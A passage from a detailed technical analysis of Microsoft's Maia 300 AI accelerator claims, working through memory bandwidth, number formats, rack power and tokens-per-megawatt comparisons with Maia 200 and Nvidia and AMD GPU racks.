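| 8 | 62.5 GB | 1.47 | 2.83 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 31.3 GB | 1.39 | 2.68 | 5.4 |

With four accelerators per copy, tokens per rack increase by a factor of 6.9 without changing the format or improving the software. Maia 300 also reads all its memory in 16 milliseconds, about half the time Maia 200 takes, so each user gets replies about twice as fast.

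This is the best case for Microsoft's figure, because the gain comes from the hardware and users give up nothing. But it depends on the model filling more than half of Maia 200's memory. An operator could avoid that by spreading the model over more accelerators, as in the lower rows, which would shrink Maia 300's advantage towards the ratio of the bandwidths. That would also increase traffic between chips, so the best choice for Maia 200 isn't obvious from the specifications.

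### Fewer bits for each weight

The chip also reads fewer bytes if each weight has fewer bits. Microsoft's August paper includes a small public model, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose weights occupy 14.14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. One user's conversation of 16,384 tokens adds 0.94 gigabytes of key-value state. The following illustrative example applies the two chips' bandwidths to that model with its weights in eight and four bits. It keeps the key-value state in 16 bits, leaves out the formats' scale factors, and assumes one user and perfect use of the bandwidth.

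| | Weights in 8 bits | Weights in 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights read per token | 7.07 GB | 3.54 GB |
| Key-value state read per token | 0.94 GB | 0.94 GB |
| Total read per token | 8.01 GB | 4.48 GB |
| Upper limit on Maia 200 | 874 tokens/s | 1,560 tokens/s |
| Upper limit on Maia 300 | 2,250 tokens/s | 4,020 tokens/s |

Maia 300 is 2.57 times as fast as Maia 200 when both run the model in four bits or both run it in eight. But if Maia 200 uses eight bits and Maia 300 uses four, the gain is 4,020/874, or 4.6 times per accelerator and 9.2 times per rack. A change of format could therefore more than account for the rest of Microsoft's sevenfold gain per rack, and its figure would be modest.

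That comparison would be hard to justify, since Maia 200 also has fast FP4 arithmetic, which Microsoft advertised at launch. The August paper also describes support for MXFP formats, so Maia 300's "enhanced" MXFP4 improves on a capability the old chip already had. An eight-bit baseline would make sense only if the model's answers were good enough with Maia 300's version of MXFP4 but not with Maia 200's.

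The formats below three bits are a bigger difference. Because Maia 300 uses them only for storage, they reduce the bytes read but don't speed up the arithmetic. If Maia 200 runs the Qwen model with four-bit weights and Maia 300 stores the same weights in 2.5 bits, Maia 300 reads 3.15 gigabytes per token and reaches 5,720 tokens per second. That is 3.65 times Maia 200's limit per chip, and 7.3 times per rack.

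So formats below three bits could also close the gap, at least for a single user. With many users, the key-value state makes up more of the data, so smaller weights save less unless the state shrinks too. The larger concern is that many models would lose accuracy, because a format with 2.5 bits per weight can distinguish only about six values, compared with 16 in a four-bit format. Maia 200 can also compress data by storing only eight or four values out of every 16 and restoring the full block as it loads them. This works for models that tolerate having the other values set to zero.

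### Using more of the available bandwidth

Both examples so far assume that the chips read memory at their full rated speed. ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that Maia 200 came very close to its theoretical maximum in matrix multiplication, but the August paper shows that this is true only of compute-bound jobs, where the chip reached up to 99.7% of its peak in BF16 and 96% in FP8. In memory-bound jobs, it reached at most 51.4% of its bandwidth in BF16 and 56% in FP8. Microsoft attributes the lower BF16 result to the matrices' small size.

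Maia 200 therefore leaves nearly half its bandwidth unused in the type of work that dominates decode. If Maia 300 reached 70% where the old chip reached 51.4%, the gain per accelerator would be 3.5:

2.57 × 70 / 51.4 = 3.5

Maia 300's "non-uniform" memory could help. A computing chiplet can reach nearby HBM stacks faster than distant ones, and software can place data next to the chiplet that will use it. Placement doesn't raise the rated 18 terabytes per second, though. It also partly solves a problem that Microsoft created by dividing the chip, because data on the far side from the chiplet that needs it now has further to travel. If the software places data badly, Maia 300 could use a smaller share of its bandwidth than Maia 200 does of its own.

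Higher bandwidth is also harder to use fully. At the rated speed, Maia 200 reads one of the Qwen model's larger matrices, of 136 megabytes, in 19 microseconds, and Maia 300 needs only 7.5. Any fixed delay in starting the transfer then takes up a larger share of the total. If half of Maia 200's time were a delay that the new chip didn't shorten, the gain would be just 1.44:

1 / (0.5/2.57 + 0.5) = 1.44

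The 2.57 is therefore a ceiling for equally efficient chips, and they might not reach it even in pure decode. Microsoft may have reduced the delays, but only tests on the new hardware would show by how much.

Better use of the hardware might also raise the gain in prefill above 1.36. On Maia 200, attention runs well below the rated peak, partly because softmax, a calculation that turns scores into proportions, runs on slower vector units. Each matrix unit can do about 85 times as many operations per second in FP4 as the vector unit beside it can in 16-bit formats, so a small amount of softmax can hold up a large amount of matrix work. Peddie reports that Maia 300 has new vector instructions for softmax and for converting numbers to narrow formats. These should help most with long prompts.

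### The network between accelerators

Large models run on many accelerators at once, and a chip waiting for another chip's results produces no tokens. Suppose Maia 200 spends 26.5% of its decode time waiting on the network. If Maia 300 removed all that delay and also read memory 2.57 times as fast, it would decode 3.5 times as fast. If the delay stayed the same, the faster memory would make decoding only 1.8 times as fast. Microsoft therefore had to improve the network to get the full benefit of the faster memory.

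Fixed links connect the four accelerators in a Maia 200 tray. Each chip uses 20 of its 28 network ports for these links and the other eight for the switches, so only 0.4 of its 1.4 terabytes per second can leave the tray through the switches. Bandwidth between racks is even more limited, with one upward link for every three from the accelerators. These limits affect mixture-of-experts models most.

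Maia 300 has direct links only between pairs of accelerators in a tray. Six switch chips connect all 96 in the rack, and optical switches join up to 128 racks into a group of 12,288 that Microsoft calls a superpod. The same Ethernet network carries traffic within racks and between them. Many other systems use one network inside the rack (scale-up) and a separate one between racks (scale-out). According to Deutscher, moving data between the two networks can involve the host processor or a separate network card, while Maia 300 can shift bandwidth between the two kinds of traffic to suit the workload.

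Maia 200 already used Ethernet and Microsoft's own transfer protocol across the whole cluster, so the single network is a smaller change from that chip than from GPU systems. The larger number of accelerators in each rack may matter more. Peddie explains that Microsoft keeps tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the work of each matrix, inside one rack because the chips must communicate constantly. A model can now spread that work over up to 96 chips instead of 48.

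Microsoft lets other forms of parallelism cross racks, including placing a model's experts on different chips. Several racks then produce the model's output together, and "tokens per rack" is an average across them. The sevenfold figure could be a measurement of a single rack or an average of this kind.

### Dividing the rack between prefill and decode

Microsoft can also adjust how many accelerators it assigns to prefill and to decode. InfoQ notes that the key-value state moves between the two groups without leaving the Ethernet network. Maia 200 already supports this division to some extent, with clock settings that suit it to either phase. The right division changes with the new chip because decode speeds up more than prefill.

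Suppose a Maia 200 rack has 24 accelerators on prefill and 24 on decode, all fully busy. With the same equal split, a Maia 300 rack would have 48 on each. Prefill would be 2.7 times as fast and decode 5.1 times as fast, so the decode group would be idle nearly half the time and the rack would complete only 2.7 times as many requests. If Microsoft instead put 63 accelerators on prefill and 33 on decode, both groups, and therefore the rack, would be about 3.5 times as fast.

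Resizing the groups thus brings the rack up to the roofline table's limit for a half-and-half mix, but no higher. It can help more if prefill and decode previously shared accelerators and long prompts interrupted other users' replies. A sevenfold gain is most plausible for a service with short prompts and long answers, where almost the whole rack would do decode.

### The missing test conditions

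Peddie, Deutscher and Chiappetta report the sevenfold figure without a model, context length, number format or reply speed, and they don't say whether the two racks ran the same settings. Without these details, we can't tell how much of the extra factor of 1.36 comes from more users, fewer bits or better use of the hardware. Because the claim is "up to" seven times, Microsoft could have picked the most favourable combination.

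The required reply speed alone can change the result greatly. Microsoft's August paper uses limits of 20 to 30 milliseconds per token. With one copy of the trillion-weight model on four accelerators, each Maia 200 can read 210 gigabytes per step under the 30-millisecond limit, which leaves 85 gigabytes for users after the weights. Under the 20-millisecond limit, it can read 140 gigabytes, which leaves only 15. Maia 300 meets both limits with its memory full.

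| Time allowed per token | Accelerators sharing one copy | Gain in tokens per rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 milliseconds | 4 | 7.2 |
| 20 milliseconds | 4 | 27 |
| 20 milliseconds | 16 | 5.9 |

The hardware, model and number format are the same in all three rows. The gain of 27 comes from running Maia 200 in a way no sensible operator would choose, with nearly all its bandwidth going to reading weights for a few users. Spreading the model over 16 accelerators fixes that and reduces the gain to 5.9. To interpret Microsoft's figure, an outsider would need to know the promised reply speed and whether the engineers tuned the Maia 200 rack as carefully as the Maia 300 rack.

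## Two and a half times the performance per watt

Microsoft claims seven times the tokens per rack but "more than 2.5 times" the performance per watt, because a Maia 300 rack needs far more power than a Maia 200 rack. A gain of 2.5 times means 60% less energy per token. Peddie says both figures are for a full rack, which suggests that Microsoft counted the whole rack's power. Counting only the chips' power gives nearly the same result if a Maia 300 chip is rated at about 1 kilowatt.

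### Counting the whole rack

Dividing the gain in throughput by the gain per watt gives the increase in power:

7 / 2.5 = 2.8

A Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts. If that is 2.8 times the power of a Maia 200 rack, the older rack draws about 60 kilowatts. That would be 1.24 kilowatts per accelerator, compared with 1.74 for Maia 300.

No power figure for a Maia 200 rack has been published to compare with the 60 kilowatts, but 60 is possible. The chips are rated at 36 kilowatts in total, which would leave 24, or 2 per tray, for everything else in the rack. The table gives the gain in performance per watt for other values of the Maia 200 rack's power, assuming sevenfold throughput and 167 kilowatts for the new rack.

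| Assumed power of a Maia 200 rack | Accelerators' share of it | Gain in performance per watt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 kW | 72% | 2.1 |
| 60 kW | 60% | 2.5 |
| 70 kW | 51% | 2.9 |
| 80 kW | 45% | 3.4 |

If a Maia 200 rack drew 50 kilowatts under full load, Microsoft's two claims could not both be true of the same rack-level test.

Microsoft's sevenfold throughput figure and its 2.5-fold performance-per-watt figure may come from different tests, the first from its best case and the second from a more ordinary one. If throughput rose only fivefold in the ordinary case, power would have doubled, and the Maia 200 rack would draw about 84 kilowatts.

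For a data-centre operator, 2.5 is usually the more useful of the two numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1 Electrical* explains that floor space costs far less than the electrical and cooling equipment needed to run a server. An operator with 10 megawatts for racks could run about 168 Maia 200 racks at 60 kilowatts each, or 60 Maia 300 racks. The new racks would produce 2.5 times as many tokens in total and take up about a third of the floor positions.

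### Counting only the chips

The sevenfold gain per rack is 3.5-fold per accelerator, because the new rack holds twice as many. If chip power rises from 750 watts to 1 kilowatt, the gain per watt is:

3.5 / (1,000 / 750) = 2.6

This is a better check than the rack calculation, which used Microsoft's 2.5 figure to work out the old rack's power. The inputs here don't depend on that figure, and the result still matches "more than 2.5".

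The weak point is the chip's 1 kilowatt rating, which comes from Schilling and looks rounded. Peddie, Deutscher and Chiappetta don't report a rating. At 950 watts, the gain would be 2.8, and at 1,050 watts it would be exactly 2.5, so on this reading a chip rated above 1,050 watts would fall short of Microsoft's figure.

Peddie's bandwidth figures give some indirect support for 1 kilowatt. He writes that Maia 300 has 2.5 times Maia 200's memory bandwidth and "roughly twice the bandwidth per watt". If those watts are for the whole chip, its power is 2.57/2 times Maia 200's 750 watts, or 964 watts. If "roughly twice" means anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 times, the range is 880 to 1,070 watts. The phrase could also refer to the memory alone, in which case it is little evidence of the chip's power rating.

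The older chip's power is better documented. Microsoft gives 750 watts for Maia 200, although heise's *Microsoft Azure* put it at "under 900 watts" when the chip launched. If it were as high as 900, the gain would be about 3.2 times, and Microsoft could have advertised a threefold improvement.

### The rest of the rack

The 96 accelerators use 1 kilowatt each, or 96 of the rack's 167 kilowatts. The other 71 kilowatts, 43% of the total, go to 24 host processors with their memory and storage, six switch chips, cooling equipment inside the rack, and losses in converting electricity to the low voltages that chips need.

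That is a lot of power for those parts. If each host processor, with its memory and storage, draws 1 kilowatt and each of the three switch trays draws 3 kilowatts, the total is 33 kilowatts. Conversion losses, pumps, fans and optical links have to account for the remaining 38, unless the 167 includes a safety margin or the accelerators draw more than 1 kilowatt at their peaks. A margin would be normal for a figure given as "up to". But if the chips' sustained rating were above 1 kilowatt, the chip-level gain would fall below 2.5.

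The cooling figures are consistent with a large power load outside the accelerators. Liquid removes more than 80% of the heat, or at least 134 kilowatts. At their reported rating, the accelerators produce 96 kilowatts of that. The remaining 38 kilowatts or more must come from other liquid-cooled parts, such as the switches.

The power each tray uses beyond its accelerators seems to have risen from about 2 kilowatts on Maia 200 to 3 on Maia 300, though both trays hold four accelerators and a host processor. The network may be one reason. When Microsoft launched Maia 200, Dighe and Levin argued that sending all traffic through switches adds delay and uses more power, and that direct links among the four chips in a tray give better performance per watt. Maia 300 has fewer direct links, so more of the traffic inside a tray must go through a switch, which by that argument uses more power.

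Accelerators nonetheless use a similar share of rack power in both generations, about 60% for Maia 200 and 57% for Maia 300, so the chip and rack calculations give similar gains. The Maia 200 share depends on an inferred rack power of 60 kilowatts, so a published figure could still distinguish between the two readings.

### Rated power and power in use

All these calculations use maximum ratings, and racks usually draw less. According to slides from a talk by Microsoft's Russinovich, the unused margin is 21% for GPU servers doing inference and 3% for those doing training. A Maia 300 rack with a 21% margin would draw about 132 kilowatts. In its POLCA project, Microsoft used this margin to fit 30% more servers into existing clusters with little loss of performance.

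A margin that is the same for both racks cancels out of the comparison. But Microsoft can measure Maia 200 in service, while for Maia 300 it may have had only the planned maximum. If the 60 kilowatts is Maia 200's measured draw, and that is also 21% below its maximum, the maximum would be about 75 kilowatts. Comparing maximum with maximum would then give a gain of 3.2, so Microsoft's figure would understate the improvement.

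Microsoft can also choose how hard to run the chips. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* distinguishes the advertised specifications of the first Maia chip from the 500 watts at which Microsoft reportedly ran it in production. Lower power often improves efficiency, because the power used by switching transistors follows approximately

power = C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance being switched, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Slower clocks usually allow a lower voltage, and the square makes the saving in power larger than the loss of speed. In decode, slowing the arithmetic units may cost few tokens.

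### Adding the building

A data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and electrical losses outside the racks add 20%. The 60-kilowatt rack then needs 72 kilowatts and the 167-kilowatt rack needs 200, but the ratio between them remains 2.8 and the gain per watt remains 2.5.

The gain changes when the racks are in different buildings. With Maia 200 in an older hall at a PUE of 1.4 and Maia 300 in a new one at 1.15, it would be:

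2.5 × 1.4 / 1.15 = 3.0

Swapping the halls would reduce the figure to 2.1. Either system could run in either hall, since Microsoft designed both for air-cooled and liquid-cooled sites. A fair comparison of the hardware would use the same hall for both.

### Where the gain could come from

Dividing the hardware improvements by the increase in power shows how much of the 2.5-fold figure they can explain. The limits in the first two rows come from the roofline calculation for the sevenfold claim and assume that both chips do the same work equally well. The rack column assumes 60 kilowatts for Maia 200.

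| Type of work | Gain per accelerator | Gain per watt, chips only | Gain per watt, whole rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited by arithmetic, as in most prefill | 1.36 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Limited by memory, as in most decode | 2.57 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft's best case | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Per watt of rated power, Maia 300 has almost no advantage in prefill. This probably understates the real gain, because the memory is less busy in prefill and the chip may draw less than its rating. But the specifications don't support a 2.5-fold gain there. "More than 2.5 times" can't be read as a minimum for every kind of work, and a service that mostly summarises long documents should expect a smaller gain.

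Even in decode, faster memory explains only about a 1.9-fold gain. As with the sevenfold claim, the rest must come from serving more users at once, storing the model in fewer bits or wasting less bandwidth.

Maia 300's computing chiplets use N2P, a newer TSMC manufacturing process that should reduce the energy for each operation, because smaller transistors generally have less capacitance and can run at a lower voltage. Dighe and Levin describe Maia 200's process only as TSMC's "latest" N3 technology, which may mean N3P. Microsoft hasn't said how much of the improvement it used to save energy and how much to make the chip faster.

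HBM4 improves performance per watt in two ways. If Peddie's "twice the bandwidth per watt" applies to the memory itself, each byte takes half as much energy to read. The higher bandwidth also shortens the time per token, so less energy per token goes to leakage, clocks and network links, which draw power whether or not the chip is producing anything.

The example below divides Maia 200's energy per token into three parts. Microsoft publishes no such breakdown, so the starting shares are invented, and so is the 25% saving in arithmetic energy from N2P. The constant power, in watts, is the same on both chips. In the last column, the data read per token falls enough to raise the throughput gain from 2.57 to 3.5.

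| Energy per token | Maia 200 | Maia 300, same data per token | Maia 300, 27% less data per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading HBM | 30 | 15 | 11 |
| Arithmetic and movement within the chip | 30 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Constant power | 40 | 15.6 | 11.4 |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 45 |
| Gain per watt | 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The largest saving in this example comes from producing tokens faster while the constant power stays the same. The total would have to fall to 38 for a 2.6-fold gain, so Maia 300 would also need to save energy inside the chip.

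Microsoft emphasizes moving less data, which affects performance per watt, but Maia 200 already did much of this. Dighe and Levin say that chip can fetch data from HBM once and send it to several parts of the processor, keep frequently used data in its own memory, and convert compact formats in hardware. These features improve on Maia 200 only to the extent that Maia 300 does them better. The new chip's main additions are the formats below three bits and the control over where data is placed. Borkar and Dighe say narrower formats allow larger models and more simultaneous sessions "within the same power envelope", which would directly increase tokens per watt if the answers remain good enough.

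Dividing the processor into chiplets works against some of this, because sending a signal between pieces of silicon generally takes more energy than sending it within one. Badly placed data would therefore waste energy as well as time.

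## Forty percent more tokens per megawatt than GPU systems

Microsoft estimates that Maia 300 will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". This is the only Maia 300 figure that compares the chip with another company's hardware, so it matters most to anyone asking whether Microsoft still needs to buy GPUs. The strength of the claim depends on which GPUs Microsoft meant. A 40% lead over Nvidia's Blackwell generation, on sale since 2025, would be a much weaker result than the same lead over Nvidia's newer Rubin, because it would probably still leave Maia 300 behind Rubin.

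### The claim and how reporters reworded it

Peddie writes that Microsoft "expects" the 40%. The Maia 300 isn't in production yet, so its figure is a projection, perhaps scaled up from prototypes or a simulator. The GPU figure could be a measurement, since Microsoft runs many GPU racks. The projection may assume software that engineers haven't finished, which would favor Maia in the comparison. But the GPUs will also be faster by 2027 than in any tests Microsoft ran, because Nvidia and AMD keep improving the software for chips they have already sold.

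The sevenfold claim includes the words "up to", but neither Deutscher nor Chiappetta reports the 40% with that qualifier, so it sounds like a typical result or an average over several kinds of work. Deutscher doesn't give the GPU model, language model, number format or reply speed for the 40% figure, or say whether the megawatt covers the racks or the whole building.

Some retellings left out more detail. Chiappetta replaces "leading GPU-based systems" with "competing GPU solutions", which could mean any GPU on the market. The headline of *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain* (Amir, 2026) gives "a 40% efficiency bump" with no baseline. The 2.5x in the same headline is a gain over Maia 200, so a reader could easily assume that the 40% is too. The headline is also misleading about raw compute, which rises by up to 36% over Maia 200.

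Heute sums up the chip as offering more performance for less energy. A 40% gain in tokens per megawatt can mean more output, lower power use, or some of each. An operator could get 20% more tokens with 14% less power (1.2/0.86 = 1.4), but producing 40% more tokens would take the same power as the GPU system.

### Which GPU systems Microsoft may have meant

Deutscher thinks the phrase "is likely a reference to Nvidia Corp. products", a reasonable guess because Nvidia sells most of the GPUs used for AI. The phrase could also refer to AMD products. Microsoft wrote "systems" in the plural, and Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip As It Works To Reduce* (2026) quotes a Yahoo Finance report that names both companies as suppliers Microsoft wants to rely on less.

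The word "systems" also suggests racks rather than single chips. Nvidia's main products for large models are racks of 72 GPUs. The GB200 and GB300 racks belong to the Blackwell generation, and Vera Rubin is their successor. AMD's equivalent is the 72-GPU Helios rack. The table uses the ratings Nvidia and AMD had announced by early 2026, and shipped products may differ slightly.

| System | Accelerators per rack | Memory per accelerator | Bandwidth per accelerator | Peak FP4 per accelerator | Availability |
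| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maia 300 | 96 | 288 GB | 18 TB/s | Up to 13.8 petaFLOPS | 2027 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 10 petaFLOPS | 2025 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 15 petaFLOPS | Second half of 2025 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 50 petaFLOPS | Planned for second half of 2026 |
| AMD Helios (MI455X) | 72 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 40 petaFLOPS | Planned for second half of 2026 |

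The Blackwell FP4 figures are for ordinary calculations. Nvidia also advertises higher figures that apply only when many of the values are zero. It rates Rubin at 50 petaFLOPS for inference and 35 for training.

In October 2025, Microsoft announced a cluster of more than 4,600 GB300 GPUs for OpenAI's work, so it had a year of operating data on Blackwell racks when it made the Maia 300 claim. It had less experience with Rubin, but enough to run tests, since it had its first Vera Rubin rack running by March 2026. A month later, Converge Digest reported that the cloud company Nscale had expanded a deal with Microsoft to include more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs at a campus in Norway.

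Deutscher finds that a Maia 300 chip has the same memory capacity as a Rubin chip but about 20% less bandwidth (18% by the ratings in the table). A Maia 300 rack, however, has more memory bandwidth than a Vera Rubin rack, at 1,728 terabytes per second compared with 1,584, because it holds 96 accelerators rather than 72. Neither comparison is enough to verify the 40% figure, which also depends on power.

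### What the ratings allow

Comparing the racks' bandwidth per watt gives a rough limit on Maia 300's lead in most decode, and comparing their peak arithmetic per watt does the same for most prefill. Blackwell racks draw 120 to 142 kilowatts, depending on the version and the server maker. According to press reports, a Vera Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the operator runs the GPUs. The Maia 300 figures use the rack's maximum of 167 kilowatts.

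| GPU rack | Assumed rack power | Maia 300's bandwidth per kilowatt, relative to the GPU rack | Maia 300's peak FP4 per kilowatt, relative to the GPU rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 | 132 kW | 2.4 | 1.45 |
| GB300 | 140 kW | 2.5 | 1.03 |
| Vera Rubin, lower power setting | 190 kW | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| Vera Rubin, higher power setting | 230 kW | 1.5 | 0.51 |

Against GB300, a 40% lead looks easy to reach. Maia 300 has 2.5 times the bandwidth per kilowatt and about the same peak arithmetic. If m is the share of the GB300 rack's energy that goes on memory-bound work, and both systems come equally close to their limits, Maia's overall advantage is:

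gain = 1 / (m/2.5 + (1 − m)/1.03)

This equals 1.4 when m is about 45%. A service that splits its energy almost evenly between prefill and decode would therefore show the lead Microsoft claims. A chat service that is mostly decode should show a larger lead.

At the higher power setting, Maia 300 has 1.5 times Vera Rubin's bandwidth per kilowatt but only half its arithmetic, so it would reach a 40% lead only if about 96% of the Rubin rack's energy went to memory-bound work. At the lower setting, Maia's lead is only 24% even on pure decode. Maia could still exceed these limits if it wastes less of its bandwidth than Rubin or reads fewer bytes per token. Rubin could also fall short of its peak arithmetic at the lower setting, in which case the 0.42 ratio for arithmetic per kilowatt would be too pessimistic about Maia.

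An AMD Helios rack has 1,411 terabytes per second of bandwidth. It would match Maia 300's bandwidth per kilowatt if it drew 136 kilowatts, and Maia would lead by 40% if Helios drew 191. Each Helios accelerator also has nearly three times Maia's peak FP4 compute, so Helios would do much better in prefill at either power draw.

GB300 therefore seems the likelier baseline. It was the newest GPU system that Microsoft ran in large numbers, and measuring against it gives Maia 300 a 40% lead on an ordinary mix of work. The ratings don't rule out Rubin, though, and a comparison limited to decode could support Rubin as the baseline.

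### Nvidia's own gains between generations

Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin delivers up to 10 times Blackwell's inference throughput per watt. If the full factor of 10 held for all work, a system that produces 40% more tokens per megawatt than Blackwell would produce about a seventh as many as Rubin.

The tenfold gain is unlikely to hold for all work. By the ratings above, Rubin has 1.7 to 2.0 times GB300's bandwidth and 2.0 to 2.5 times its peak FP4 performance per kilowatt. Compared with the older GB200, the FP4 gain per kilowatt is as high as 3.5 times. The rest of the tenfold gain has to come from other sources, such as better software, more efficient networking or a comparison at a reply speed that Blackwell can barely reach. At such a speed, the Blackwell rack can serve very few users, so almost any newer system will look many times better. The sevenfold Maia claim has the same weakness.

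A safer estimate for ordinary use is that Rubin produces 1.7 to 2.5 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300. If Maia 300 beats GB300 by 40%, it then produces between 57% and 84% of Rubin's tokens per megawatt, so it wouldn't be the most efficient chip available. Microsoft might still prefer it because it can have Maia made without paying Nvidia's margin.

The GPU systems that led the market in October 2026 may not lead it when Maia 300 arrives. Nvidia's roadmap lists a further version, Rubin Ultra, for the second half of 2027. Microsoft starts deploying Maia 300 that same year and may deploy most of its first million chips before the year ends.

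### Why Microsoft counts tokens per megawatt

A data centre has a grid connection of a fixed size, and a larger one can take years to arrange. If a site has 100 megawatts for racks, 40% more tokens per megawatt means 40% more output from the same connection. GPUs would need 140 megawatts to match it. If demand is fixed, the same output needs 1/1.4 of the power, or about 29% less.

The power savings would be large at the scale Microsoft is planning. One gigawatt of Maia 300 racks would produce as many tokens as 1.4 gigawatts of the GPU racks in Microsoft's comparison, so Microsoft would need 400 megawatts less. Peddie compares a gigawatt with the output of a typical nuclear reactor.

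Using less electricity saves little compared with the price of the hardware. Suppose a GPU rack costs $4 million, draws 140 kilowatts and runs for five years on electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour. The electricity costs about $490,000. Cutting that by 29% saves $140,000, or 3.5% of the price of the rack. The better argument for measuring tokens per megawatt is that power is scarce. An operator with money but no spare megawatts can't add racks, so it can sell more tokens only by getting more from each megawatt.

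Microsoft would gain less than 40% across a site that also does other work. If 60% of a site's power goes to inference that suits Maia and the rest has to stay on GPUs, replacing the GPUs in the first group raises total output by 24%:

0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.24

### Objections to the unit

InfoQ reported that practitioners questioned "the tokens-per-watt claim that leads the announcement". This description fits the 40% figure, but it could also refer to the 1.7 times figure for Maia 200, which Microsoft gave in tokens per watt on the same day. The two figures share most of the same problems, since both compare a Maia chip with unnamed GPUs on undisclosed settings.

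Some of the problems come from the unit, tokens per megawatt, and would remain even if Microsoft named the GPU. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200* (2026), an analyst firm's infographic about the earlier chip, describes efficient inference as a balance of accuracy, latency, throughput, cost and energy. Tokens per megawatt covers throughput and energy but not accuracy, latency (how long users wait) or cost.

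Higher hardware costs could cancel the gain in tokens per megawatt. If a megawatt of Maia racks costs 50% more than a megawatt of GPU racks, the hardware cost per token is 7% higher despite the 40% lead (1.5/1.4 = 1.07). Microsoft's racks are probably cheaper, for the reason already given, but the company hasn't published their price. A customer renting the chips would care about Microsoft's price per token, which need not follow either the hardware cost or the power use.

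Accuracy matters because a token is only useful as part of a good answer. Suppose Maia 300 stores a model in fewer bits than the GPU does, and the rounding makes the model reason at greater length before it reaches the right answer. A 40% lead in tokens would shrink to a 22% lead in answers (1.4/1.15) if the model needed 15% more tokens per answer, and to zero if it needed 40% more. A test that counted only tokens would miss this loss, because the extra tokens would still count as output. To detect it, a tester would have to give both systems the same questions and count correct answers per unit of energy.

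The token count also depends on which tokens are included. Suppose a user sends a coding assistant a prompt of 10,000 tokens, of which the system has already processed 9,000 and saved the results, and the reply is 500 tokens long. The count could be all 10,500 tokens, the 1,500 newly processed or generated, or only the 500 in the reply. The highest count is 21 times the lowest for the same work and energy. The comparison between two systems is still fair if both use the same counting rule and reuse equally much of their earlier work. But a system with more memory can save more results, and if all tokens are counted, its total can include more tokens that took almost no work to process.

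The megawatt can also be measured in more than one way. The switches that connect GPU racks to each other are outside the racks, as are the optical switches in Microsoft's superpod, so rack power excludes them and site power includes them. If the network outside the racks added 10% to the GPU system's power and 5% to Maia's, a 40% lead measured by rack power would be 47% by site power (1.4 × 1.10/1.05). With the percentages swapped, it would be 34%.

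Tokens per megawatt can still be a useful measure for Microsoft's own planning. The company knows its hardware costs, can test whether a compressed model still answers well, and sets the reply speeds for Copilot and Teams. Once it has fixed all of those, it makes sense to maximise the number of tokens it gets from a site's power. Outsiders don't know what values Microsoft chose, and a single percentage can't describe the gap between two systems unless the gap is the same at every reply speed.

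### One pair of systems, different leads

Reply speed is the easiest missing condition to illustrate. The example below uses invented numbers for a small accelerator and a large GPU.

| | Small accelerator | Large GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory bandwidth | 10 TB/s | 20 TB/s |
| Power, including a share of the rack | 1 kW | 3 kW |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt | 10 TB/s | 6.7 TB/s |

Both chips run the same model, with 20 gigabytes of weights and 0.5 gigabytes of stored conversation per user. Both have enough memory for all their users, and reading memory takes up all the time. As before, each step reads the weights once and every user's conversation once. With a bandwidth of B gigabytes per millisecond and a limit of T milliseconds per token, the number of users it can serve is:

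users = (B × T − 20) / 0.5

At 10 terabytes per second, the accelerator can read 160 gigabytes in the 16 milliseconds each token takes. The weights account for 20 gigabytes, leaving 140, which is enough for 280 users at 0.5 gigabytes each. Each user gets 62.5 tokens per second, so the accelerator produces 17,500 tokens per second from one kilowatt, or 17.5 million per megawatt.

| Time per token | Speed for each user | Users: accelerator | Users: GPU | Tokens per second per megawatt: accelerator | Tokens per second per megawatt: GPU | Accelerator's lead |
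| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 ms | 62.5 tokens/s | 280 | 600 | 17.5 million | 12.5 million | 40% |
| 4 ms | 250 tokens/s | 40 | 120 | 10.0 million | 10.0 million | None |
| 3 ms | 333 tokens/s | 20 | 80 | 6.7 million | 8.9 million | −25% |

Although the accelerator always has 50% more bandwidth per kilowatt, its lead in tokens per megawatt disappears when users want fast replies. At 4 milliseconds per step, it can read only 40 gigabytes, and the weights take up half of that. The GPU can read 80 gigabytes in the same time, so the weights take up a quarter, leaving a larger share of its bandwidth for serving users. At 3 milliseconds, the difference is large enough to put the GPU ahead.

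A company selling the accelerator could truthfully advertise 40% more tokens per megawatt based on an ordinary chat service, and a company selling the GPU could just as truthfully advertise 33% more (8.9/6.7) based on something like the premium fast modes that some AI companies sell.

The accelerator's engineers can remedy this by dividing the model between two accelerators, so that each holds 10 gigabytes of weights. At 4 milliseconds per token, each accelerator then has room for 60 users instead of 40, and the pair produces 15 million tokens per second per megawatt, 50% more than the GPU. But the two chips have to exchange results at every step. If that takes 1 of the 4 milliseconds, each accelerator has room for only 40 users again and the lead disappears. So the outcome at high reply speeds depends on the network and on how well the engineers have tuned both systems, which a table of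 chip specifications doesn't show.

In the same example, the apparent lead changes if the two systems run at different speeds. The accelerator appears to lead by 75% when it takes 16 milliseconds per token and the GPU takes 4, but the GPU appears to lead by 25% when those speeds are swapped.

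## Checking the figures against each other and against independent tests

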